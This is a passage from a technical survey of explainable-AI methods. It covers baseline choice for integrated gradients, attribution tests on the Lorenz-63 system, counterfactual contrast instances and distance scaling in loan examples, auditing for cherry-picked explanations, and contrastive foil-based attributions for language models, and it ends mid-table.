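The choice of neutral reference also matters. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that an image of random noise, like a black one, contains no objects. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that, on 500 photographs, integrated gradients had a quality score of 0.156 with an all-zero image as the reference, 0.272 with a uniform image of the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph. Scores for a method that follows a different path from the reference to the photograph varied much less,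 between 0.314 and 0.345.

These scores do not show that the blurred copy is the right reference. Such tests typically replace the highlighted pixels with some filler and measure how the output changes, so they also need a baseline. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that the choice of filler changes which attribution method scores best, even for a linear model. With zeros as the filler, integrated gradients and input×gradient are among the best possible methods on one common test, but with random noise, other methods score better.

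Some researchers deliberately choose a baseline that isn't neutral. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains a classifier that looks for tumours in tissue slides. The classifier receives each slide as lists of numbers, in which zero may have an unintended meaning, and the dataset average tends to resemble the more common class. The paper therefore compares slides that contain tumours with patches from slides that don't, and reports clearer maps. A neutral baseline is a reasonable default for finding what in an image supports a class, but a pathologist who wants to know what distinguishes this tissue from healthy tissue needs a healthy baseline.

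### Testing explanations against known equations

The climate maps look plausible, but that is weak evidence about how a network works, and there is no answer key to check them against. Higgs and colleagues built one for a much simpler system. Lorenz-63, which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963, describes a simplified convecting fluid with three numbers that change over time:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z$$

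The system is chaotic. Its state traces a path with two lobes, like a butterfly's wings. Small errors usually stay small within a lobe, but in the corridor between the lobes a tiny change can determine which lobe the system enters next. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, and it reached an $R^2$ of 0.9999.

Because the equations are exact, they also determine the rate at which each predicted number should change with each starting number. These rates form a three-by-three matrix $J$, in which $J_{ji}$ is the effect of input $i$ on output $j$. Higgs and colleagues replaced the network's gradients with $J$ in the formulas for three families of methods. This gave them a network-independent benchmark for each family.

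| Family | Methods tested | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, no reference | Plain gradient | $J_{ji}$ |
| Built-in reference | Input×gradient, three versions of LRP | $x_i\,J_{ji}$ |
| Chosen reference | Integrated gradients, Shapley values | $(x_i - r_i)$ times the average of $J_{ji}$ along the path from $r$ to $x$ |

Each family agreed best with its own benchmark across 500 states. The sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching benchmark, but only at 0.19 to 0.33 with a mismatched one. The signs agreed in 90% to 100% of cases with the matching benchmark and in 65% to 76% with a mismatched one, so checking only whether each input raises or lowers the forecast would miss most of the difference.

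The version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions was an exception. Its scores had a correlation of 0.68 with input×gradient, compared with 0.95 for the other two versions. Each LRP rule implies its own reference, so an analyst who picks a rule in the software also chooses a comparison without seeing it.

### Good forecasts with the wrong reasons

Higgs and colleagues also found that the explanations tended to be least physically realistic where the forecasts were most accurate. For six of the seven methods, agreement with the matching benchmark was worst in the stable lobes and best in the unstable corridor, while forecast errors tended to be smallest in the lobes.

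The likely reason is that small errors do not grow in stable regions, so a network can forecast well there even with the wrong sensitivities. In the corridor, it needs roughly the right sensitivities to forecast at all.

Many states do not fit this pattern. Higgs and colleagues measured instability by how unevenly small changes grow in different directions. For those six methods, instability had a rank correlation with disagreement of between −0.46 and −0.80, but its correlation with forecast error was only 0.23. The measure of agreement may also contribute to the pattern, because it compares the directions of two sets of numbers, and direction is easier to get right when one effect dominates, as it does in the corridor.

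When an explanation disagrees with the physics, the method may have misdescribed the network, or it may have correctly reported dependencies that are unphysical. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* by training four networks on simulations of a convecting fluid and comparing each network's gradients with gradients from the physical equations.

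All four networks forecast well, with average errors below about 12% even after 100 steps. The most accurate network also had the most realistic gradients. Their average similarity to the physical gradients was about 0.8, where 1 means the same pattern. But the second most accurate network scored only about 0.3, no better than the least accurate. When the researchers perturbed the starting state, each network responded much as its own gradients predicted. The unrealistic gradients therefore accurately described networks that had learned the wrong dependencies.

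### Choosing a reference for a physical system

Higgs and colleagues repeated their integrated gradients analysis with another reference to show how much the results depend on that choice. When they compared every state with the average state, the two lobes looked about equally important. When they instead used an extreme state at the far edge of the left lobe, importance was almost zero near that state and grew towards the right lobe. An input can therefore look important simply because its value is far from the reference.

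They also computed Shapley values with references drawn from real states near each explained state. The result resembled the plain gradient, with high importance in the corridor. With close references, Shapley values measure the effect of a small, realistic change, which is nearly what a gradient measures.

They advise analysts to decide on the question first, then choose a physically meaningful reference that answers it, and report that reference with every attribution. For a weather forecast, the reference could be the usual conditions for that day of the year, another forecast, or an observed state with similar large-scale weather. If a method has a built-in reference, analysts should work out what zero means in the preprocessed data. They also recommend avoiding the positive-only version of LRP when a prediction can go up or down, because it discards the opposing evidence.

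A single real year is a realistic reference, but it brings its own fluctuations into the comparison. Even when both ends are real states, the straight line that integrated gradients follows between them can pass through physically impossible states, much like the unrealistic hybrids in Shapley calculations. Higgs and colleagues suggest grouping strongly correlated inputs, such as the grid points of one weather front, so that they change together.

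## Finding the nearest case with the opposite decision

To explain why a model rejected a loan applicant, an analyst can compare the applicant with a contrast instance, a similar applicant whom the model accepts. This doesn't carry over directly to a numeric prediction, such as a forecast of 15.4°C, because it has no opposite. Most of the literature calls the contrast instance a counterfactual, and it also suggests what the rejected applicant could change. Different measures of closeness can lead to different contrast instances.

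### Real neighbours and generated points

The analyst can search existing data for the nearest unlike neighbour, the closest point with a different outcome:

$$x_{\text{NUN}} = \arg\min_{z \in D,\; F(z) \neq F(x)} d(x, z)$$

Here $D$ is the dataset, $F(x)$ is the model's decision and $d$ is a distance. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) uses this definition, in which "different outcome" means a different prediction. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the nearest training case whose true label differs from the model's prediction for $x$.

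The two definitions disagree when the model makes mistakes. Suppose the nearest borrower who repaid a loan is someone the model would have rejected. Comparing a rejected applicant with this borrower cannot explain the rejection, because the model rejects both. This could happen often with the Lending Club model in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, which predicted the true outcome for only 56% of test loans. *NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) introduced a method of the same name that avoids the problem. According to *counterfactuals* (2023), a paper on a software package, the method searches only among cases that the model classifies correctly, so label and prediction agree.

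The alternative is to generate a new point. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, does this by solving

$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda}\; \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $y'$ is the desired output. The first term penalises missing that output, and the second penalises moving away from the explained instance. The search raises the weight $\lambda$ until the output is close enough to $y'$. It starts from several random points, because any single search can get stuck, and keeps the best result.

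Researchers judge contrast instances mainly by proximity (a small distance from the explained instance), sparsity (few changed features) and plausibility (resemblance to real cases). These criteria can conflict, as in an example from *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026). A model rejects a 25-year-old who earns €25,000, but would accept the same person at 70 on the same income, or at 35 on €65,000. The first change involves only one feature, but the second is smaller once age and income are on comparable scales.

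A generated point can be closer to the original than any real case is, but it may describe a case that could not exist. With photographs, for example, changes too small for people to notice can give an image a different label. *S-CFE* (2024) therefore adds a term that pulls the generated point towards real cases with the desired outcome. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) lets users impose conditions, which could include a rule that an applicant's age cannot fall.

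Zhu and colleagues found that the nearest unlike neighbour tends to be closer where the classes overlap. They suggest showing contrast instances there and feature attributions where the classes are well separated. They recommend giving no explanation where the model has seen too little data.

### How to scale the distance

To put features such as income and years in the job on a common scale, Wachter and colleagues divide each difference by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how far people typically are from the median:

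$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}, \qquad \mathrm{MAD}_k = \operatorname{median}_j \bigl|X_{j,k} - \operatorname{median}_l X_{l,k}\bigr|$$

If the MAD is 15,000 dollars for income and three years for time in the job, then a difference of 5,000 dollars counts as much as a difference of one year. Unlike the standard deviation, the MAD is hardly affected by a few extreme values.

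Adding absolute differences also favours changing few features. Suppose a score has to rise by 10 points, and each scaled unit of feature A adds 2 points while each unit of B adds 1. Changing A alone by 5 units gives a total difference of 5, while changing A by 4 and B by 2 gives 6. With squared differences, changing A alone gives 25 and changing both gives 20, so the search changes both.

Wachter and colleagues tested three distance measures on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, entrance exam score and race. They asked what would have to change about a student for the network to predict an average grade.

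| Distance | Black student, GPA 3.3, exam 28.0 | White student, GPA 2.7, exam 18.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared differences, unscaled | GPA 5.3, exam 28.9, white | GPA 8.4, exam 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by standard deviation | GPA 3.4, exam 33.4, white | GPA 2.9, exam 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | exam 33.5, white | exam 34.9 |

The unscaled distance counts a one-point change in GPA the same as a one-point change in exam score, although GPAs vary much less, so it produces cases with impossible GPAs. The version scaled by median absolute deviation (MAD) does not change the GPA.

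The Black student's contrast instance is white under all three distances, which is evidence that the network's prediction depends on race. For the same network, the white student's contrast instances are also white, so a contrast instance that leaves a protected feature unchanged does not show that the model ignores that feature.

The MAD formula does not work for most yes-or-no features because it divides by the MAD, which is zero whenever more than half of the people share a value. Someone then has to decide separately how much a change of race or gender should count. Optimisers also handle such features poorly. When the search could set race to any number, it returned values such as 0.9 and −1.0, where 0 means white and 1 means Black. For the table above, the researchers ran the search once for each race and kept the closer result.

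### Real datasets contain few good pairs

Real cases are plausible by definition, but they may differ from the explained instance in too many features to be useful. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, call a contrast instance "good" if it differs in at most two features. In their example, an app predicts whether a person is over the alcohol limit for driving. An 80-kilogram man who has drunk six units in an hour on an empty stomach is over the limit. A similar man who drank the same amount over an hour and a half is under it, which suggests that waiting would help. A woman of the same weight who drank 6.5 units over three hours with a full meal is also under the limit, but she differs in four ways, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered.

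Keane and Smyth compared all pairs of cases from different classes in 20 widely used datasets. In 17 of them, the share of good pairs rounded to zero, and more than 90% of pairs differed in at least five features. The highest share of good pairs was 1.5%, in the blood alcohol data.

These percentages overstate the problem for individual explanations, because each case needs only one good partner. In a dataset on abalone, a shellfish, each of the 4,177 cases has about 3,700 possible partners. If every case had exactly one good partner, good pairs would make up about 0.03% of the total, which also rounds to zero. The count also treated any difference between two numbers, however small, as a change. When the researchers ignored small differences, most cases still had no good partner, but just over 20% of the abalone cases and 4% of the cases in a liver dataset did.

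Keane and Smyth therefore use the good pairs that do exist as patterns for new contrast instances. *A Few Good Counterfactuals* (2021) describes each pair as a template that shows which features to change and which to keep. Suppose an 85-kilogram man is over the limit after drinking six units in an hour, and the data contain no good partner for him. The method finds the most similar case that does have a good partner, which is the 80-kilogram man. He and his partner differ only in drinking time, so the method changes the new man's time to an hour and a half and runs the model again. If the model still predicts that he is over the limit, the method tries the drinking times of other people who were under the limit.

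On five datasets, only about 11% of cases already had a good partner. Copying values from the most similar pair raised this to just over 40%, and trying further values raised it to just under 94%. The new contrast instances were, on average, 10% to 20% farther from the explained instance than the existing good partners. Each value comes from a real case, but the combination may not occur in any real case, so the result can be as unrealistic as the hybrids in Shapley calculations. The limit of two features comes from research on how people learn categories, and Keane and Smyth did not test whether it produces better explanations.

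NICE also starts with a real case, the nearest unlike neighbour, and copies its values into the instance being explained one feature at a time. In each round it tries every remaining feature and keeps the change that scores best on sparsity, proximity or plausibility, whichever the user has chosen. It stops when the decision changes. In the worst case it copies every value and ends up with the neighbour itself, so it always finds an answer. Brughmans and colleagues report that NICE outperformed existing methods on these criteria across 40 datasets.

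The explanation depends heavily on the choice of method. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023), ten algorithms gave widely different explanations for the same applicant in an Australian credit dataset.

### Five alternatives to one rejection

Hinns and colleagues use a small example to show that the explanation an applicant receives can depend on the measure of closeness. A model rejects a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 and has a temporary job. It would accept each of the five candidates in the table. The last column is an additional calculation that uses a different income scale.

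| Candidate | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Scaled distance | Distance with income scaled over €0–100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €28,000 | Male | Temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 | 1.000 |
| 2 | €30,000 | Female | Permanent | 35 | 3 | 1.500 | 1.415 |
| 3 | €26,000 | Female | Permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 | 1.020 |
| 4 | €35,000 | Male | Temporary | 32 | 3 | 1.470 | 1.082 |
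| 5 | €30,000 | Male | Permanent | 35 | 4 | 1.803 | 1.733 |

Candidate 1 is nearest if we count the number of changes. The explanation would be that the applicant would have got the loan if she earned €3,000 more and were a man. Candidate 3 is nearest by scaled distance, and the explanation would be that she would have got the loan if she earned €1,000 more, had a permanent job and were one year older, with no change of gender.

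The scaled distance sets the lowest income among the applicant and the candidates to 0 and the highest to 1, and does the same for age. A change of gender or job type counts as 1. The distances for the two leading candidates are

$$d_1 = \sqrt{0.3^2 + 1^2} = 1.044, \qquad d_3 = \sqrt{0.1^2 + 1^2 + 0.2^2} = 1.025$$

The incomes span only €10,000, so a raise of €3,000 counts as 0.3. If the scale runs from 0 to €100,000 instead, the same raise counts as 0.03, and candidate 1 becomes nearer than candidate 3, with a distance of 1.000 against 1.020. If age is also scaled from 0 to 100 years, candidate 3 is nearer again, at 1.0001 against 1.0004. With the original scales but absolute instead of squared differences, the two tie at 1.3.

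Whether the explanation includes gender depends only on the distance measure, since the model, the applicant and the candidates stay the same. The two candidates are almost equally far from the applicant because each changes one yes-or-no feature, which adds 1 to the distance, and they otherwise differ only in small changes to income and age. Counting a change of gender as equal to getting a permanent job is a choice, and it doesn't take into account which change the applicant could make.

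Candidate 1 does not prove that gender mattered, because the extra €3,000 in income might have been enough by itself. The lender can find out by running the model on a woman who earns €28,000 and is otherwise identical to the applicant. The table already includes this comparison for candidate 5, who differs from candidate 2 only in gender. The model accepts both, so candidate 5's change of gender was unnecessary.

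### Cherry-picking

Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking relative to a procedure that someone fixes without regard to the results. The procedure specifies the models, the explanation methods and a ranking rule that also settles ties. Together, the models and methods determine a set of possible explanations for each instance $x$, and the rule ranks them. An explanation $e$ is cherry-picked if it does not come first:

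$$\operatorname{rank}_x(e) > 1$$

Giving the applicant candidate 3 is cherry-picking if the rule is to change as few features as possible, and giving her candidate 1 is cherry-picking if the rule is the original scaled distance, even though only candidate 1 would alert her to a possible role for gender. The definition therefore covers departures from a rule but not the choice of a bad rule. Hinns and colleagues assume that the rule is sound and say that soundness depends on the task.

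The researchers tested whether an auditor could detect cherry-picking in explanations of a random forest trained on the census income data. They generated the explanations with DiCE, a tool for producing contrast instances. The version they used replaces random features with values from other people, starting with one feature and adding more until the prediction changes. It returns the first success, so the result depends on the random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. The researchers compared explanations that could change any feature with explanations selected to leave sex, relationship and marital status unchanged.

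In one test, the auditor had the complete code and ten possible explanations for each person. When the declared rule was distance, checking ten people was enough to show that some explanations were not the best available. When the rule was the number of changes, the auditor found no such explanations among the first ten people, but found them for 8 of the first 100. Counting changes produces many ties, so an auditor has to check more cases.

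A larger experiment used 50 random seeds for training the model and 50 for the search, each with and without the restriction on sensitive features, for 200 runs. Every run explained predictions for the same 500 people. In 25 of the 100 matched pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one, so an auditor who relied on sparsity would have preferred it. Changing the search seed affected the scores more than changing the model seed, and switching to another of DiCE's search methods affected them more than changing either seed.

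This ordinary variation in proximity, plausibility and sparsity was often larger than the effect of selection on them. The size of the variation may be specific to DiCE and this dataset, and an exhaustive search would presumably vary less. But most methods don't search exhaustively, because the number of possible contrast instances is enormous.

An auditor who sees only the explanations can rarely prove anything. One exception is when a lender says it uses a linear model, but its explanations imply that earning more helps women and hurts men. A linear model that adds up income and gender cannot do this, because it gives income the same weight for everybody.

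Since quality scores are unreliable evidence of selection, Hinns and colleagues recommend restricting the choices in advance:

- Developers of explanation software should let users control every random seed.
- Companies should disclose their settings, their seeds and the amount of computation, preferably as a number of evaluations instead of a time limit.
- If a method has to be random, a policy should fix the seeds beforehand or require results from several seeds.
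- Auditors should rerun the declared procedure and test how much the results change with other seeds and settings.
- Regulators should agree on standard procedures for each field, such as banking.

Rerunning a procedure shows that it could have produced the reported explanations, but not whether the company tried anything else. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to be more useful than explanations of individual decisions for determining whether a model discriminates systematically.

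### Using contrast instances as references

A contrast instance shows which features to change but not how much each one contributed. Shapley values can measure these contributions if the contrast instance is the reference. The attributions then depend on which candidate is chosen. Gender gets an attribution of zero against candidate 3, who is also a woman, while job type and age get zero against candidate 1.

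Suppose that every change in candidates 1 and 3 is necessary for approval, and that the attributions explain the yes-or-no decision. Gender then gets half the credit when candidate 1 is the reference, none when candidate 3 is, and the average, a quarter, when both are. Using several contrast instances therefore makes the explanation depend less on which one ranks first.

CF-SHAP, the method in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, finds the 100 training cases nearest to each rejected applicant that the model would accept, and computes Shapley values with them as references. It measures distance in quantiles, so moving from the 30th to the 45th percentile of income counts as 0.15. It also reports a direction for each feature by checking whether the references' average value is higher or lower than the applicant's. The Shapley value alone does not show the direction, because a feature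 can count against an applicant for being too low or too high.

The paper evaluates explanations by simulating rejected applicants who act on them. Each applicant changes only the few features that contributed most to the rejection, moving them in the directions the explanation indicates and in random proportions until the model accepts the applicant. The score, called counterfactual-ability, is the negative of the total shift in quantiles, so a higher score means the applicant needed smaller changes to be accepted.

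The table compares CF-SHAP with Shapley values that use accepted cases in general as references. Each figure is the percentage of cases in which CF-SHAP scored higher minus the percentage in which it scored lower. The wine model predicts quality, so its "rejected" cases are wines with an unfavourable prediction.

| Nearest cases used | Home-equity credit, 1 / 5 features changed | Lending Club, 1 / 5 features changed | Wine quality, 1 / 5 features changed |
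|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.6 / −31.7 | −28.0 / 8.0 | −0.4 / 8.5 |
| 10 | −1.9 / 5.3 | −14.0 / 21.6 | 9.6 / 19.1 |
| 100 | −1.0 / 6.4 | −7.8 / 17.1 | 7.9 / 9.7 |
| 1,000 | −0.7 / 3.7 | −1.2 / 7.7 | 0.7 / −37.0 |

With 100 neighbours, CF-SHAP beat the alternatives on all three datasets when applicants could change two or more features. When they could change only one, it did slightly worse on home-equity credit and clearly worse on Lending Club, despite the paper's general claim that it does better on all three. The single nearest neighbour was usually a poor reference, probably because one case gives little information about where the model's decision changes. A thousand neighbours can include cases that don't resemble the applicant.

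The comparison does not isolate the effect of the references, because CF-SHAP gave each applicant individual directions while the other method used the same directions for everyone. The applicants were also simulated, and real people may not be able to change their most important features.

Some researchers derive importance scores from contrast instances more simply, by counting how often each feature changes. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that these counts can miss differences in how much each feature matters to the decision. In its example, a contrast instance changes five features, but the model ignores feature 5, and the original decision requires feature 1 together with either feature 2 or both features 3 and 4.

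| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share by counting changes | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Shapley value | 7/12 | 3/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 |

Counting gives the irrelevant feature as much credit as the essential one. Albini and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if the Shapley values explain the yes-or-no decision and every change in the contrast instance is necessary, meaning that undoing any of the changes restores the original decision. Each changed feature then gets an equal share, as in the calculation for candidates 1 and 3.

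Undoing unnecessary changes always leads to a contrast instance with only necessary ones. On three datasets, including Lending Club, this altered feature rankings based on counting more than those based on Shapley values. The rank correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.03 to 0.77 for counting and 0.43 to 0.84 for Shapley values. Undoing changes can also make a contrast instance less plausible, because some may have been there only to keep the case realistic. For example, a contrast instance might include both a higher income and a permanent job, even if the higher income alone would change the model's decision.

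## Choosing the alternative word when explaining a language model

In the loan examples, each contrast instance is an input changed enough to change the decision. An analyst can instead keep the input the same and name another output, the foil. A model that accepts or rejects loans has only one possible foil for each decision. A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and picks each token from tens of thousands of candidates, and every candidate it doesn't pick is a possible foil.

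### Three explanations of one word

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) showed how much the explanation can depend on the foil. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking".

| Question | Word that stands out |
|---|---|
| Why "barking"? | from |
| Why "barking" rather than "crying"? | dog |
| Why "barking" rather than "walking"? | stop |

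Without a foil, the explanation usually highlights the word just before the prediction, which here is "from". A verb ending in "-ing" should follow "from", but "crying" and "walking" would fit as well as "barking". "Dog" makes "barking" more likely than "crying", and "stop" makes it more likely than "walking" because it suggests that the dog is doing something unwelcome.

Yin and Neubig adapted existing attribution methods to include the foil. A language model gives every candidate token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Let $q(y_t \mid x)$ be the logit of the predicted token, $q(y_f \mid x)$ the logit of the foil, and $x_i$ the embedding of input token $i$, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. Gradient × input, which appeared in the climate studies as input×gradient, normally uses the gradient of the predicted token's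 logit. The contrastive version uses the gradient of the difference between the two logits:

$$S^{GI}_i = \nabla_{x_i}\bigl(q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x)\bigr) \cdot x_i$$

Erasure replaces a token's embedding with zeros and runs the model again. If $x_{\neg i}$ is the input without token $i$, the contrastive score is

$$S^{E}_i = \bigl[q(y_t \mid x) - q(y_t \mid x_{\neg i})\bigr] - \bigl[q(y_f \mid x) - q(y_f \mid x_{\neg i})\bigr]$$

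Both formulas amount to the attribution for the prediction minus the attribution for the foil. Some made-up numbers show the effect:

| Input word | For "barking" | For "crying" | For "walking" | "Barking" minus "crying" | "Barking" minus "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| stop | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| dog | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| from | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

"From" contributes most to all three candidates, so it almost disappears after the subtraction.

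Both methods still need a reference when a foil is named. They compare each token with an embedding of zeros, which does not correspond to any actual word.

### Tests on minimally different sentences

To test whether contrastive explanations identify the right words, Yin and Neubig needed predictions for which those words are known. They used BLiMP, a collection of minimally different sentence pairs, one grammatical and one ungrammatical. For example, "Many teenagers were helping" can continue with "themselves" but not "herself", and the evidence for this is the word "teenagers". They took five grammatical phenomena, such as subject-verb agreement, and wrote rules to find the evidence automatically. They report 12 sentence patterns, but their results list 11.

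They explained the predictions of GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion), using the ungrammatical word as the foil. One of their measures, mean reciprocal rank, sorts the input tokens by attribution. An explanation scores 1 if the evidence comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third, and so on. Averaging the published scores over the 11 patterns gives:

| Method | GPT-2 | GPT-Neo |
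|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gradient × input | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Erasure | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Contrastive erasure | 0.65 | 0.73 |

The contrastive versions did better on average, but contrastive gradient × input was no better than a random order for GPT-Neo.

The benefit also depends on how far the evidence is from the prediction. For GPT-2, contrastive gradient × input beat the ordinary version on all seven patterns in which the evidence was, on average, at least two words before the prediction, but did worse on all four in which it was usually the word just before. In "Craig explored that grocery store", for instance, "that" requires a singular noun. On the simplest of these four patterns, where nothing separates the evidence from the predicted word, the ordinary version scored 0.98 and the contrastive one 0.60 or less. But a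 method that always highlighted the last word would also do very well there, so the ordinary version's high scores are weak evidence that it found the reason for the prediction.

The rules may also miss evidence that the model uses. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, repeated the test without two of the verb patterns. Many sentences in those patterns begin with words like "many" or "most", which show that the subject is plural just as well as the noun does. They also tried a method that adds up, across the model's layers, how much each token changes the gap between the two logits. It matched the grammatical evidence better than contrastive gradients or erasure did, so the choice of attribution method matters even after the analyst has chosen the foil.

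An explanation can agree with the rules of grammar without describing the model. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) tests whether changing the highlighted tokens changes the prediction. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used the second-ranked label as the foil, masked the tokens with the highest contrastive attributions, and had a second language model fill the gaps with text that fits the foil. They masked more tokens until the first model's prediction flipped or half the text was masked. A better explanation should need less masking to flip the prediction.

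With one of the three editing models, an average of 35.5% of a film review had to be masked using contrastive erasure, 40.5% using contrastive gradient × input, and 44.6% using randomly chosen tokens. For news articles with four possible topics, the figures were 42.0%, 43.1% and 44.0%. Contrastive explanations can therefore be barely more useful than random selection for some tasks, although the 50% limit on masking narrows the differences.

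### Whether people predict the model better

Yin and Neubig also tested whether explanations help people predict GPT-2's output. They chose 20 pairs of words that are easy to confuse. Ten pairs came from grammatical patterns in BLiMP, such as "cat" and "cats". The other ten had high confusion scores on Wikipedia text. To compute the score for words $a$ and $b$, they measured how much probability GPT-2 gave to $b$ in places where the text has $a$, and the reverse, and took the smaller value:

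$$C(a,b) = \min\bigl(P(a \to b),\, P(b \to a)\bigr)$$

Taking the smaller value ensures that the confusion is mutual. "Wine" and "grape" scored highest of the selected pairs, which also included "son" and "brother".

Ten graduate students in machine learning each judged ten word pairs, with 40 sentences per pair, for a total of 4,000 judgments. They saw the start of each sentence and two candidate words, usually with an explanation, and guessed which word GPT-2 had given the higher probability. GPT-2 was right in exactly half the sentences, so participants who always chose the correct word would do no better than chance.

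| Explanation | Correct guesses | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Found useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive gradient × input | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive erasure | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Naming the foil raised people's accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points, or three more correct guesses in 200 (p = 0.05). When GPT-2 was wrong, people guessed at about chance level whichever explanation they saw, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to use explanations to understand errors. The test also favoured contrastive explanations because it used confusable pairs, whereas most of GPT-2's predictions have no single obvious alternative.

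### When the foil matters

When a model has few possible outputs, naming the foil may barely change the explanation. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary and contrastive attributions for text classifiers. When there were only two realistic labels, the two had a correlation above 0.99, which makes sense because evidence for a positive review is also evidence against a negative one. With five medical occupations or eight classes of animal, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.99, depending on the model. The two differed more when a model's top two labels had similar scores.

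Eberle and colleagues also asked people to mark the words that justify an occupation. Annotators marked eight words on average when asked why someone was, say, a surgeon, but only four when asked why the person was a surgeon rather than a physician. For one surgeon, they left out "medical degree" when answering the second question, since a physician would have one too. Jacovi and colleagues' method cancels out such shared evidence.

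A language model has very many possible outputs, but many of them give similar explanations when used as foils. Yin and Neubig computed explanations for common words against 10,000 foils each and grouped the foils whose explanations were similar. When the prediction was "he", one group contained female pronouns such as "she", "her" and "herself". For "black", one group contained other colours and another contained words such as "Asian" and "English". Changing the foil for "black" from "white" to "green" would probably change the explanation little, whereas changing it to "Asian" would make the explanation about a different meaning of "black".

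The foil can also come from the model itself. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) uses the token that a translation model would have produced without the preceding sentences. In one example, the model continues the French "Sont-" with "elles" (feminine "they") when it has the context and with "ils" (masculine "they") when it does not. The contrastive question is then which part of the context led the model to produce "elles" rather than "ils". *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) applies the same idea to systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. This way of choosing the foil only helps with questions about the effect of context.

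### Selecting failures to explain

To explain why a model failed, an analyst needs a foil that represents success. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such foils in failures on four standard benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), GAIA2 (multi-step tasks with software tools), MATH (mathematics problems) and EvalPlus (programming). The failures came from Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion parameters, or 4 billion for GAIA2. The study used AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for language models, to explain the gap between the logits of the wrong token and the foil.

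In one example, a user asks for a Japan travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare, without commas. The model begins "In the land of thy golden halls" and then writes a comma. This error is easy to locate, but errors are harder to locate in a wrong answer to a mathematics problem, which may contain hundreds of tokens. Tan and colleagues therefore asked four language models (GPT-5.2, GPT-OSS-120B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2-Thinking) to identify the first wrong token. When at least two agreed on a token, human annotators checked it and corrected the choice if necessary.

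On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two models agreed to within three tokens in 87% to 89% of cases, and on the exact token in 56% to 74%. Human annotators approved 86% to 97% of the looser matches. Both agreement rates are far above chance, but a tolerance of three tokens is generous because the attribution explains a single token, and even two tokens earlier the model is choosing among different alternatives.

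Tan and colleagues then looked for an alternative among the model's ten most likely tokens at that position and chose the highest-ranked one that would lead to a correct answer. If none would, they checked the top ten of a larger Qwen3 model, and if that failed too, they tried to think of a suitable token themselves. For the itinerary, the alternative was "and".

They then applied two further conditions. Substituting the alternative for the wrong token had to put the answer back on a correct path, a requirement they call strict recovery. The logit of the wrong token also had to exceed that of the alternative by more than 1. The ratio of two tokens' probabilities is

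$$\frac{p_{\text{wrong}}}{p_{\text{alternative}}} = e^{\,\ell_{\text{wrong}} - \ell_{\text{alternative}}}$$

so a gap of 1 means that the model considered the wrong token $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as likely. The threshold also guards against rounding, since running the same model at lower numerical precision can shift logit differences by up to about 0.5.

Most failures did not pass the filter:

| | IFEval | GAIA2 | MATH | EvalPlus |
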